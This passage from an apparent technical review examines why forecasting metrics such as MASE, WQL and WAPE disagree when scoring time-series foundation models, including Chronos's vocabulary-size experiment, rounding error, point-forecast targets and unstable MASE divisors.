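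Ahmed and colleagues had earlier compared the two placements for two foundation models that make point forecasts. Scaled targets lowered the MASE of LightGTS from 1.33 to 1.11 and that of GTT from 1.62 to 1.03. However, the versions with scaled targets also discarded scaled values beyond 10, because dividing by the very small variation in some histories can make later values enormous. Discarding these values may account for part of the gain. The comparison reports only MASE, so it is unclear whether a pooled metric would also have improved.

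Berthelier and colleagues provide a harder test for scaled targets, because they judged the models by mean squared error in original units. This metric gives large series even more weight than WAPE does, and it is the same as the training loss when that loss is computed in original units. They trained PatchTST with squared error and tested it on users and dates absent from the training data. The table shows the results for 24-step forecasts from 168 steps of history.

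| Dataset | Test error, loss in original units | Test error, loss on scaled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 7.30 | 7.27 |

Computing the loss on scaled targets gave lower error on the scale-dependent metric, even though computing it on unscaled targets should favour that metric. The margin was 37% on electricity and very small on the other two datasets. On artificial data with shorter windows, both methods gave the same error. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that a model generalises better when it learns equally from small and large series, but they did not test this directly.

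They also repeated the experiment with DLinear, a much simpler linear model. Training on scaled targets again reduced the error sharply on electricity, from 2.74 to 1.49. It raised the error slightly on road traffic, from 12.01 to 12.08, and on solar power with the longest windows, from 2.73 to 2.75. So a loss with the same weights as the metric sometimes has a small advantage, but in these experiments whatever makes training on scaled targets work better more often outweighed it.

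## The Chronos vocabulary experiment

Stepka and colleagues changed the scale on which models computed their training loss. In the 2024 vocabulary experiment, Ansari and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed how finely Chronos rounds its data. Finer rounding kept improving MASE, but beyond a certain point it made WQL worse. They suspected that this conflict came from the metrics. The weighting of series may well contribute, but it can't fully explain the conflict, because WQL can only get worse if some forecasts get worse.

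### From values to tokens

Chronos divides each value by s, the mean absolute value of the series' history, and rounds the result to the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced bin centres between −15 and 15. Two special tokens, one for padding and missing values and one for the end of a series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. Chronos converts a predicted token back into a number by multiplying the token's bin centre by s.

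Neighbouring centres are 30 ÷ 4,093 apart, which is about 0.0073 on the scaled axis and 0.0073 × s in the series' own units. Rounding can move a value by up to half that distance. The largest shift is about 0.02 units at the shop that sells about 5 units a day and about 18 units at the shop that sells about 5,000.

As a share of sales, the two shifts are equal. How much harm they do depends on how far the series moves around its level. Ansari and colleagues demonstrate this by adding 1, 10 or 50 to a sine wave that swings between −1 and 1. With 1 added, about 270 bins cover the distance from trough to peak. With 50 added, s is 50 and the bins are 0.37 apart, so only five or six cover that distance and the smooth wave becomes a series of steps.

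Sparse series have a different problem. If a series is zero except for a spike of 1 every 50 steps, its s is 0.02, so the highest value Chronos can represent is 15 × 0.02, or 0.3, which is too low to represent the spikes. A larger vocabulary makes the bins narrower but leaves the range at −15 to 15, so it helps with the shifted sine wave but not the spikes.

Chronos forecasts one step at a time. It draws a token at random from its predicted probabilities, adds the token to the history, and predicts the next one. Ansari and colleagues generated 20 such paths for each series and estimated the median and the other quantiles from the 20 values at each step.

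### Cross-entropy and bin width

For one step, the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is scale-invariant because the tokens already represent scaled values.

Cross-entropy loss does not depend on how far the other bins are from the correct one. Suppose two models both give the correct bin a probability of 20%. The first puts the other 80% on the bin next to it, and the second puts that 80% on a bin 500 places away, a distance of 3.7 times the series' mean absolute value. Both have a loss of 1.61, although the second model's forecasts are far worse by any of the metrics discussed so far. Chronos therefore has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

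The loss also depends on the width of the bins. If each bin is split in two and the model divides its probability evenly between the halves, the correct bin has half the probability it had before. The loss rises by log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), even though the forecast is the same. Going from 1,022 bins to 4,094 makes each bin about a quarter as wide and adds about 1.39 nats. The raw losses of models with different vocabularies are therefore not comparable.

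In *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 600 million parameters to forecast, using several ways of turning values into tokens. The table shows their results for Chronos's method, which divides by the mean and spaces the bins evenly. The third column subtracts log 2 for each doubling of the vocabulary.

| Vocabulary size | Training loss | Loss adjusted for bin width | MASE |
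|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 4.87 |
| 1,024 | 1.70 | 1.01 | 3.15 |
| 4,096 | 2.65 | 0.57 | 2.47 |

The raw loss doubles while MASE halves, so Roger and colleagues concluded that the loss was irrelevant and concentrated on MASE. After the adjustment, however, the loss falls along with MASE. The adjustment is rough because it assumes that the bins covered the same range at every vocabulary size and were narrow compared with the spread of the forecasts, which is doubtful for the smallest vocabulary.

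Ansari and colleagues write that one expects the training loss to improve with precision. This can only be true of a loss adjusted for bin width, because the raw loss would normally go up as precision increases.

### The result and the proposed explanation

Ansari and colleagues ran the experiment on the version of Chronos with 46 million parameters. They varied the vocabulary size and kept the other settings of their main experiments, including 200,000 training steps with 256 sequences each. They tested the models on 15 datasets that had also supplied training data and 27 that had not. As the vocabulary grew, MASE improved modestly, while WQL first improved and then deteriorated. They plotted the scores but described only these trends in the text.

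Each score in the plot is the geometric mean, over datasets, of the model's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error, so a dataset with large values has no more influence on the combined WQL than any other. Series with large values can dominate only within their own dataset, so scale can explain the conflict only through differences between series in the same dataset.

They hypothesize that the conflict is "an artifact of the chosen metrics". The training loss and MASE are both scale-invariant, so they should improve together. WQL is scale-dependent, follows the loss less closely, and "behaves less predictably as precision increases".

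This explains why WQL need not improve, but not why it gets worse. The training loss treats large and small series the same at every vocabulary size, so the weighting in training did not change. For WQL to rise, the forecasts for some series must have become less accurate at some quantile levels. WQL's weighting of the series only determines how much this affects the score.

Ansari and colleagues suggest a possible reason for it in a general point about choosing a vocabulary. If the bins are too wide, rounding makes the forecasts inaccurate. If they are too narrow, few training values fall into each one, and the model may generalise poorly. Finer bins could therefore help some series and harm others, and MASE and WQL would then weigh the gains and losses differently.

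### An invented example with two series

Suppose two series both average 100. Their bins are then equally wide, at 2.94 units with 1,022 bins and 0.73 units with 4,094 bins. One series is steady, with a seasonal error of 1, and the other is volatile, with a seasonal error of 20. Before rounding, the forecast errors for both follow a normal distribution and give a MASE of 1. Rounding then adds an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a bin of zero.

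| | MASE, steady series | MASE, volatile series | Average MASE | Pooled WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,022 bins | 1.215 | 1.001 | 1.108 | 10.61% |
| 4,094 bins | 1.014 | 1.000 | 1.007 | 10.51% |
| 4,094 bins, volatile series 1.5% worse | 1.014 | 1.015 | 1.015 | 10.66% |

With 1,022 bins, each bin is almost three times as wide as the steady series' typical error, so rounding makes that series' forecasts much worse but barely affects the volatile series. Quadrupling the number of bins lowers the average MASE by about 9% but the pooled error by only about 1%, because most of the pooled error comes from the volatile series, whose forecasts barely improve with narrower bins.

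The last row adds a small penalty for having fewer training values in each bin. If the volatile series' error rises by 1.5%, the average MASE still falls by about 8%, but the pooled error now rises by about 0.4%.

There is reason to expect such a penalty to fall on the volatile series, because the model has to learn sensible probabilities for more bins. With 4,094 bins, the range that contains about 95% of likely outcomes covers about 137 bins for the volatile series and about seven for the steady one.

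The example also reproduces the turning point in WQL. Going from 254 bins to 1,022 would lower the pooled error by about 7.5%, even with the same 1.5% penalty, because rounding is severe with only 254 bins. The pooled error first falls and then rises as bins are added, while MASE falls with both increases.

For normally distributed errors, a simple rule describes the cost of rounding as long as the bins are not much wider than the typical error:

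relative increase in error ≈ (bin width ÷ mean absolute error)² ÷ (12π)

A bin as wide as the mean absolute error adds about 2.7% to that error. Halving the width cuts the increase to about 0.7%, so the benefit of extra bins shrinks quickly. Extra bins help most with series whose forecast errors are small relative to their level.

The published WQL scores allow a rough estimate of the benefit of finer bins on real data. On daily exchange rates, the 46-million-parameter model has a WQL of 0.013, which suggests a mean absolute error of about 1.7% of the level. By the same calculation, rounding would add about 8% to the error with 1,022 bins and 0.5% with 4,094. But on 35 of the 42 datasets, this model's WQL is above 0.05. If the series in such a dataset are similar, rounding to 1,022 bins adds at most about 0.5% to the error.

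On most datasets, then, going beyond about a thousand bins could improve WQL only a little, and even a slight deterioration elsewhere could outweigh that improvement. MASE could improve more on datasets that contained some very steady series. This supports part of the hypothesis, since MASE should respond more to precision, but it doesn't explain the deterioration itself. The 1.5% in the example is also an invented number.

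### Weighting, outer quantiles or chance

WQL differs from MASE both in how it weights the series and in which quantiles it covers (see the earlier two-by-two table). If finer bins made the outer quantiles less accurate but did not affect the median, WQL could get worse even on a dataset whose series were all the same size.

One possible cause is that the model gives a little probability to irrelevant tokens. Suppose each one gets 0.001%. Their combined probability at each step would be 0.75% with 750 irrelevant tokens and 3% with 3,000. Over a 24-step forecast, the share of paths with at least one stray value would rise from about 17% to about 52%. Since Chronos adds each value it draws to the history, one stray value can also distort the rest of the path. These distortions would have little effect on the median of 20 paths but a large effect on the highest and lowest values.

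No one has reported measuring this effect in Chronos, and there is some evidence against it. Ansari and colleagues plotted the predicted distributions for three series and found that they covered contiguous bins, even though the loss ignores the distance between bins. They still suggest changing the loss to give some credit to bins near the correct one, partly to make the model more robust where training values are scarce. If that change removed the deterioration in WQL, sparse bins would be the likely cause.

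The outer quantiles are also harder to estimate from 20 paths than the median. For normally distributed outcomes and a perfect model, using 20 random draws instead of the exact quantiles raises the expected loss by about 4% at the median and about 7% at levels 0.1 and 0.9. WQL therefore includes more sampling error than MASE, but the increase is the same for every vocabulary size, so it can't explain the turning point by itself.

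The hypothesis has another weak point. Cross-entropy evaluates the whole predicted distribution, not only the median. If a metric improves because it resembles the training loss, SQL should improve at least as reliably as MASE, since it is scale-invariant and covers the whole range of quantiles. Ansari and colleagues did not report SQL, so whether it improved is unknown.

Calculating WAPE and SQL at each vocabulary size would separate the possible causes. The table shows what each result would mean, given that MASE improves and WQL gets worse.

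| | SQL improves | SQL gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| **WAPE improves** | Outer quantiles of the large series | Outer quantiles in general |
| **WAPE gets worse** | Weighting of series | Both weighting and outer quantiles |

The test would be cheap, at about $3,800 for five vocabulary sizes with three training runs each. Ansari and colleagues put the cost of training the 46-million-parameter model once at $253, for just under eight hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

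Anyone with the original forecasts could do a simpler check, without training any models, by examining each dataset separately. If the weighting is responsible, the conflict should be concentrated in datasets whose series have very different seasonal errors.

The matched training runs by Stepka and colleagues give the hypothesis limited support. In some of them, a scale-invariant loss improved MASE and worsened WQL, but WQL usually improved as well. The runs also differed in the weighting used in training, which the vocabulary experiment held constant.

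The conflict between the metrics could also be due to chance. The main results for Chronos contain a similar conflict between two models with the same vocabulary. On the 15 datasets that also supplied training data, the 46-million-parameter model has a slightly better relative MASE than the 20-million-parameter model (0.727 against 0.732) but a slightly worse relative WQL (0.603 against 0.598), averaged over three training runs. On weekly electricity consumption alone, the larger model's MASE is 0.6% lower but its WQL is 9% higher.

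Results on individual datasets can be noisy too. In *Byte Pair Encoding for Efficient Time Series Forecasting*, Götz, Kollovieh and colleagues (2026) trained small Chronos models with six random seeds and tested them on five datasets. The standard deviation of the mean squared error between seeds averaged 4.2%. Combining dozens of datasets reduces this noise, but five of the 27 new datasets in the Chronos benchmarks have 14 series or fewer, with one test window per series. Each counts as much as one with 100,000 series. A 1% worsening in the combined WQL would be hard to interpret without repeated training runs.

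### Finer bins can also worsen MASE

Roger and colleagues' results with other tokenizers most directly challenge the idea that WQL turned upwards because it is scale-dependent. Besides the Chronos method, they tried two alternatives. One divides by the mean, as Chronos does, but places the bins according to a normal distribution, so they are narrower near the centre and wider in the tails. The other standardises each series by its mean and standard deviation, then uses evenly spaced bins. They trained each version twice, once from random parameters and once from those of a language model. The table shows MASE for each vocabulary size.

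| Scaling and bins | Initial parameters | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, even bins (as in Chronos) | language model | 4.868 | 3.147 | 2.473 |
| Mean, even bins (as in Chronos) | random | 5.226 | 3.440 | 2.705 |
| Mean, normal bins | language model | 2.813 | 2.519 | 2.554 |
| Mean, normal bins | random | 2.606 | 2.473 | 2.853 |
| Standardised, even bins | language model | 2.342 | 2.389 | 2.594 |
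| Standardised, even bins | random | 2.557 | 2.481 | 2.639 |

With the Chronos method, MASE improved at every step. With the other two methods, it worsened by 1% to 15% between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens in all four cases. In three of the four, it had improved before that, the same pattern Ansari and colleagues saw in WQL. MASE and the training loss are both scale-invariant, so scale dependence can't explain this worsening.

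The difference between the methods is probably due to how much rounding error there was to remove. With 512 tokens, the Chronos method scored about as badly as a forecaster that always chose the correct bin, so nearly all of its error came from rounding. Standardising largely avoids this problem because it makes the width of a bin depend on how much a series varies, not on its level. A steady series around 10,000 then gets as many useful bins as one around 10. With little rounding error left, the disadvantages of a large vocabulary are easier to see.

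This favours the trade-off explanation. In the original experiment, MASE may have kept improving because rounding still caused errors on steady series, while WQL, which depends mostly on series with large changes, had already started to worsen. If so, the weighting determines the vocabulary size at which each metric starts to worsen, and MASE would eventually worsen too.

The evidence is limited because Roger and colleagues used a much larger model than the Chronos experiment did, trained it on different data, tuned the training settings separately for each version, and reported a single score for each. The smallest of the four deteriorations, 1.4%, may be noise. They did not report WQL, so their study can't show whether the two metrics conflict.

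### Coarser bins, longer patterns

Götz and colleagues found that very coarse rounding can be enough for good forecasts. Their method standardises each series, sorts the values into bins between −5 and 5 standard deviations, and then merges frequent sequences of bins into single tokens, much as language models merge frequent letter combinations. They compared 126, 37 and 22 bins on seven datasets with five model sizes. Using 22 bins gave the lowest mean squared error in 25 of the 35 combinations of dataset and model size.

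Fewer bins also make patterns repeat more often, so the tokens become longer. With 126 bins, the average token covered about two time steps, and with 22 it covered about four. The comparison therefore changes both the number of bins and the token length, and Götz and colleagues attribute the better forecasts mainly to the longer tokens.

They also trained models with 37 bins and no merging, so that each token stood for one value, as in Chronos. These models had a lower mean squared error than the corresponding Chronos models in all 25 comparisons, which covered five datasets and five model sizes. The small model's error on electricity data, for example, was 0.211, compared with 0.261 for the small Chronos model. The two kinds of model also differed in how they scaled the series and in the range the bins covered, so the number of bins may not be the reason. But bins 0.27 standard deviations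 wide evidently did not prevent these models from outperforming models with far more bins.

Some of the lost precision can also be recovered afterwards. Chronos always converts a token into the centre of its bin. Götz and colleagues instead use the average of the real values that fell into that bin, calculated separately for each possible previous bin. If a series has just risen from a much lower bin, for example, its true value may tend to lie in the lower part of the new one. With 22 bins, this requires only 484 averages, one for each pair of bins. They calculated these averages from the training data, without using any model's forecasts, and removed 32% of the rounding error on average.

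A forecaster who wants more precision therefore doesn't necessarily need a larger vocabulary. However, Götz and colleagues measured only mean squared error, so their results don't show how MASE or WQL would change.

### Larger vocabularies in finance

*Kronos* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2025), not to be confused with Chronos, describes a model for market prices and reaches the opposite conclusion about vocabulary size. In its experiments, a larger vocabulary reproduced the original data more accurately and also gave better forecasts. Each token represents six numbers for one period: the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, the number of units traded and their total value. A neural network learns to compress these into a 20-bit code, which allows about a million different tokens.

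A million separate tokens would make the problem of scarce training examples much worse. Shi and colleagues avoid this by splitting each code into two halves of 10 bits. The model predicts the coarse half first and then the fine half, each from 1,024 options. Each option appears far more often in the training data than any complete code does. When the model predicted both halves at the same time instead, the correlation between predicted and actual prices fell from 0.043 to 0.035.

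This makes Kronos a poor guide to what happens when one only adds bins to Chronos. It also uses different metrics. For prices and returns, Shi and colleagues report correlations between forecasts and outcomes, which don't change if every forecast for a series is doubled. For volatility, they report the mean absolute error and the share of variance explained. None of these shows whether a per-series scaled metric and a pooled one would give different results.

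The potential gain from better tokens also varies between datasets. In *OneCast*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured the error from converting series into learned tokens and back, and compared it with the error of the final forecasts. On most of their nine datasets, the conversion error was less than 10% of the forecast error. It was 2.5% for stock market data, but 40% for COVID-19 data and 47% for visits to Wikipedia pages. An average over datasets can therefore hide that more precise tokens help a lot on a few datasets and very little on the rest.

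None of these studies repeats the original test, which would require MASE and WQL for the same models at several vocabulary sizes.

| Study | What varied | Metrics | Effect of a larger vocabulary or more bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Vocabulary size | MASE, WQL | MASE improved; WQL improved, then got worse |
| Roger and colleagues | 512 to 4,096 tokens | MASE | Better with Chronos's method, mostly mixed with others |
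| Götz and colleagues | 22 to 126 bins, with merging | Mean squared error | Usually worse |
| Shi and colleagues | Size of a learned vocabulary | Correlation and others | Better |

The later Chronos-2 has no vocabulary. It works with scaled values directly and predicts quantiles instead of token probabilities. Its quantile loss, unlike cross-entropy, depends on the distance between the predicted and actual values. Without bins, there is no rounding error from binning and no shortage of training values per bin. Repeating the vocabulary experiment would therefore require the original model.

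## Disagreements that scale does not explain

Two metrics can rank models differently even on a single series, where differences in scale between series play no part, because the best forecast under one metric may be a poor one under another. When the divisor in MASE is close to zero for a few series, those series can dominate the average. On some data, MASE and WQL each hardly change from one model to another.

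### The best forecast depends on the metric

Suppose weekly demand for a product is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. One forecaster reports the median, 0, and another reports the mean, 4.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 4 | 40 |
| 4 (mean) | 4.8 | 24 |

The first forecaster has the lower absolute error and the second has the lower squared error. Dividing either column by a constant would not change which forecaster ranks first, so scale does not explain the disagreement. More data would not resolve it either, because both forecasters already know the true probabilities and differ only in the number they report.

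Unlike absolute and squared error, MASE and WAPE do not conflict for a forecaster who knows the true distribution of every series. Both use absolute errors, so that forecaster would do best on both by reporting the medians. The two metrics weight series differently, but this matters only because real models make larger mistakes on some series than on others.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The statistician, who knows the process that generates the values, forecasts the mean for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

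| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Each forecaster does best on one metric, although only the statistician knows anything about the asset. The statistician narrowly loses to the pessimist on absolute error because the distribution is very skewed, with a median only 0.455 times the mean. Reporting the median instead of the mean lowers the statistician's absolute error to 0.86, below the pessimist's 0.96.

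Gneiting concludes that it makes little sense to ask for "a forecast" and then score it with an arbitrary metric. One solution is to announce the metric in advance, so that forecasters can optimize their forecasts for it. The other is to name the target, such as the mean or the 0.9 quantile, and use a metric that is consistent for it. A metric is consistent for the mean, for example, if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of the distribution they believe in. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error and MASE for the median, and quantile loss for the quantile at its level.

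Kolassa (2020) made a similar argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 competition. A point forecast summarises a predicted distribution in one number, and the best summary depends on the error measure. His 2022 commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, gives the example of demand that follows a skewed gamma distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.678 for MAE and MASE, and 0.693 for MAPE. The decision the forecast informs should determine which number to report, and therefore which metric to use.

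The choice also affects whether forecasts add up. Suppose a shop sells ten products, each with independent demand of 0 or 10 as described above. The median for each product is 0, so the forecasts that are optimal by MASE add up to 0. But the median for the shop's total is 40, and the shop will probably sell about 40 units. Because means always add up, the later commentary calls for squared error when forecasts must be consistent across a hierarchy, unless the predicted distributions are symmetric.

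An older objection to this line of reasoning comes from *Forecasting and loss functions*, a paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting* on the related problem of matching the loss used to fit a model to the measure used to evaluate it. The paper called such matching impractical, because people use the same forecast for many purposes, and found little evidence that matching would change how methods compare.

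A recent simulation suggests that the choice between the median and the mean as the target often makes little difference but sometimes makes a large one. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) generated 7,200 series from nine kinds of process to compare classical methods with Google's TimesFM-3. They scored TimesFM-3 using two point forecasts, its median and the average of its nine quantiles, which approximates the mean. For seven of the nine processes, the MASE of the two forecasts differed by no more than 0.01.

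Intermittent demand was the main exception. In this process, a sale occurs in 30% of periods and averages 5 units. The table shows the range of scores over four history lengths, from 24 to 200 periods. The last column is the average of forecast minus outcome, divided by the historical error used in MASE.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Scaled mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every period | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
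| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Average of past demand | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

Forecasting zero in every period gives the best MASE of these forecasts, and TimesFM-3's median does almost as well because it is usually close to zero. A shop that used either forecast to order stock would keep running out. Switching to the mean of the same predicted distribution raises the model's MASE by roughly 30%, lowers its RMSSE, and removes nearly all of the bias.

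TimesFM-3's scaled quantile loss is therefore also the same in both rows, at 0.288 to 0.325. Quantile loss avoids the need to choose a single number, but the simple method of taking quantiles directly from each series' past demand still had a slightly lower loss than TimesFM-3 at every history length, from 0.282 to 0.314.

Comparing the average forecast with the average outcome can reveal this kind of disagreement. If a model does well on absolute error but poorly on squared error, and its forecasts are far too low on average, it is probably forecasting the median of a skewed distribution. Scoring its mean as well, as Ebrahim and El-Kotory did, shows how much of the disagreement comes from forecasting the median instead of the mean. Looking at one series in one forecast window also helps, because it rules out the weighting of series as a cause.

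### When the divisor of MASE is tiny

MASE can become very large if a series hardly changed in the past, as with the Danish hydropower series. Suppose a region recorded no deaths from a disease for 199 days and two on the 200th. The average daily change is about 0.01. If a forecast for the following month is off by one death a day, the region's MASE is about 100. In a dataset with 99 other regions that each have a MASE of 1, this region accounts for about half of the average.

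Something similar probably happens in the Covid Deaths dataset from the Chronos benchmarks. MASE ranges from about 31 for the best method to 102 for the worst, and the seasonal naive forecast scores 47. On most other datasets in the benchmarks, good models score between 0.5 and 2. The table shows some of the published results for Covid Deaths.

| Model | MASE | WQL |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 710 million parameters | 42.6 | 0.045 |
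| Chronos, 20 million parameters | 43.6 | 0.084 |
| DeepAR | 38.2 | 0.108 |
| Seasonal naive | 46.9 | 0.133 |

The smallest Chronos model's MASE is only 2.5% higher than the largest model's, but its WQL is 87% higher. DeepAR has a better MASE than both models but a worse WQL. WQL depends mostly on places with many deaths. MASE probably depends mostly on places where death counts barely changed over the historical period, although confirming this would require the scores for individual series.

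Dividing by the seasonal naive forecast's score brings the numbers back to a familiar range but doesn't solve the problem. The largest Chronos model's relative MASE, for example, is 42.6 ÷ 46.9, or 0.91, but if a few regions dominate both averages, they also dominate the ratio.

Covid Deaths also affects the overall results. Over the 27 datasets that Chronos had not seen in training, the relative WQL is 0.645 for the largest model and 0.678 for the smallest. Covid Deaths accounts for nearly half of that gap, but only about 3% of the corresponding gap in MASE.

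### When the divisor is noisy

A short history can make the divisor unreliable even if it is far from zero. With 24 monthly observations and a season of 12 months, the seasonal error is an average of only 12 changes. In one of Ebrahim and El-Kotory's seasonal processes, the standard deviation of the seasonal error across simulated series was 33% of its mean with 24 observations and 9% with 200. The same process generated all the series, so this variation came from chance, not from differences in difficulty.

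Such noise also raises the average MASE, because a divisor that is too small increases the score by more than an equally large error in the other direction reduces it. If v is the standard deviation of the divisor as a fraction of its mean, and the divisor is independent of the forecast errors, then roughly

average MASE ≈ (1 + v²) × MASE with the exact divisor

The increase is about 11% for v = 0.33 and less than 1% for v = 0.09. A model could therefore appear about 10% worse on series with short histories than on series with long ones, even if its errors were equally large.

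A longer history doesn't always help. In another process, with a gradually changing trend and seasonal pattern, the variation stayed between 34% and 44% at every length, probably because the trend wanders, so some series really do change much more from year to year than others.

A noisy divisor affects comparisons between models less than it affects their scores, because all models share the same divisor on each series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore based their tests on paired comparisons. When they studied the effect of history length on real M4 series, they gave the models only the last 24, 48 or 96 months but always calculated the divisor from the full history. The rise in TimesFM-3's MASE from 0.929 with the full history to 1.046 with 24 months therefore reflects worse forecasts rather than a noisier divisor.

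### Whether to average the ratios

Davydenko and Fildes object to averaging scaled errors even when no divisor is extreme. As the earlier example showed, ratios of 0.5 and 2 have a plain average of 1.25, which favours the naive benchmark. Their alternative is the average relative MAE. For each series i, let rᵢ be the method's mean absolute error divided by the benchmark's error on the same test forecasts, and let nᵢ be the number of those forecasts. Then

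AvgRelMAE = exp(Σ (nᵢ × log rᵢ) ÷ Σ nᵢ)

This weighted geometric mean treats halving and doubling symmetrically and limits the influence of extreme values. If nine series have a ratio of 0.9 and a tenth has a ratio of 100, the arithmetic mean is 10.8 and the geometric mean is 1.44. One series can still push the geometric mean above 1 despite improvements in the other nine, so Davydenko and Fildes suggest leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end if the distribution is far from normal.

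The data are 412 series of monthly sales from a consumer goods manufacturer. Software produced a forecast for each month, and experts then adjusted it by hand. The table compares the forecasts before and after adjustment on several measures.

| Measure | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Error ÷ mean sales, averaged over series | 0.36 | 0.37 |
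| The same, without the extreme 5% | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The experts made the forecasts worse according to two of the six measures and better according to the other four. All six are scale-invariant, so large series cannot explain the disagreement. Removing a few extreme values reverses the result for error divided by mean sales, which suggests that outliers cause much of the disagreement.

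The geometric mean has drawbacks too. If a method forecasts one series perfectly throughout the test period, its ratio for that series is zero and the logarithm is undefined. In the zero-or-ten example, with a single forecast per series, this would happen 60% of the time to a forecaster who reported zero. Davydenko and Fildes also point out that their measure does not reliably reflect absolute error with so few forecasts, though they consider the problem negligible with more than five per series.

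Whether the plain average is biased depends on what it is meant to measure. If a retailer's costs are proportional to scaled errors, an increase from 1 to 2 on one series adds more cost than a decrease from 1 to 0.5 on another saves, and 1.25 is the correct average cost. The geometric mean instead measures the typical proportional improvement over the benchmark.

Franses defends MASE for a different reason, which is that it suits the usual test of whether two methods are equally accurate. He ran 10,000 simulations of two equally good models, with each model producing 1,000 forecasts per run. The test statistic followed the normal distribution that the test assumes when he used absolute, squared or scaled errors, but not when he used percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors or errors relative to the naive forecast.

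For one series, dividing every error by the same number changes the average difference between two models' errors and its standard error by the same factor, so the test statistic is the same for scaled and unscaled absolute errors. The scaling in MASE therefore does no harm within a series, but this result doesn't cover averages over many series with different divisors. Franses's position is thus compatible with that of Davydenko and Fildes.

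A simple way to detect a problem with the divisors is to sort the series by MASE and calculate how much of the total comes from the top 1%. If that share is large, the median MASE or the AvgRelMAE shows whether the ranking of the models depends on those few series. Dropping them without saying so would be a mistake, because a model may really fail on them. In the intermittent process, for example, TimesFM-3 had a slightly worse MASE than the naive forecast on 64.5% to 72% of the series but a much better average MASE. The naive forecast repeats the last value, which is zero about 70% of the time. It is hard to beat by MASE when that value is zero, but it does badly when the value is a sale.

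### Data on which the scores barely move

Two models with the same median forecast have the same MASE, even if their other quantiles differ. In the zero-or-ten example, a model that forecasts zero at every quantile level has the same MASE as a model that correctly forecasts 10 at levels 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The first model has a WQL of 1 and the second has a WQL of 0.67. But if demand were zero more than 90% of the time, the correct forecast would be zero at all nine levels, so even a perfect forecaster would have a WQL of 1.

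Daily rainfall lies between these cases. Suppose 73% of days are dry and the amounts on wet days follow an exponential distribution. A forecaster who knows this but not which days will be wet should forecast zero at the seven levels up to 0.7. Only the forecasts at levels 0.8 and 0.9 can improve on zero, and getting both exactly right lowers the expected WQL from 1 to about 0.93.

The rain-gauge study from November 2026, *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, shows the effect with real models. About 73% of the days in its data are dry. In each test, Chronos uses 512 days of rainfall from an American gauge to forecast the next 64. The 46-million-parameter model's mean MASE of 0.6398 and median WQL of 1.0000 are what a forecast of zero rain would score. The table shows the average scores for 300 windows from gauges whose records were not in the training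 data.

| Chronos parameters | Cross-entropy (nats) | MASE | WQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 136.92 | 0.6466 | 0.9990 |
| 46 million | 134.65 | 0.6465 | 0.9977 |
| 201 million | 128.68 | 0.6466 | 0.9938 |
| 709 million | 126.34 | 0.6465 | 0.9900 |

The cross-entropy falls by 7.7% from the smallest model to the largest, while WQL falls by 0.9% and MASE by almost nothing. The cross-entropy is a sum over 65 tokens, so the difference is about 0.16 nats per token. The largest model therefore typically gives the correct token about 18% more probability than the smallest. All four models have the same vocabulary, so their cross-entropies are directly comparable.

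However, the larger models' 64-day forecasts may be no better, as the flat scores suggest. To calculate the cross-entropy, the researchers gave the model the actual rainfall up to the day before each prediction. For MASE and WQL, the model had to forecast all 64 days from its own samples. Knowing that it rained yesterday helps predict today's rain but is of little use two months ahead. The larger models may therefore be better mainly at short-range prediction, which has little effect on an average over 64 days.

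An insensitive metric can also create a misleading difference between datasets. The study compared these gauges with others whose records Chronos had seen in training. MASE was 5.2% higher for the gauges in the training data because those gauges recorded more rain in the test period relative to their usual day-to-day changes, not because training on them had made the forecasts worse. A forecast of zero rain would have produced nearly the same gap.

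The researchers recommend checking that a metric's value changes when the model changes before reporting that metric. One way is to count how often two clearly different models get exactly the same score, as the Chronos models did with MASE on nearly all of these windows.

For any non-negative data, forecasting zero at all nine quantile levels gives a WQL of exactly 1. In the original Chronos results for monthly sales of car parts, the four main models have a WQL between 1.02 and 1.06, which is better than the seasonal naive forecast's 1.60 but worse than a forecast of zero.

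## Reading a benchmark in which the metrics disagree

A leaderboard score averages thousands of forecast errors, in several rounds, into one number. Two models can change places between metrics because the metrics weight series differently. They may also do so for more mundane reasons: the scores combine tasks differently or use different denominators, or the models are too close to separate.

### From forecast errors to one score

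GIFT-Eval and fev-bench share a basic recipe, which Ansari and colleagues also used for Chronos:

1. Calculate a metric for the model on each task (a dataset with a fixed frequency and horizon).
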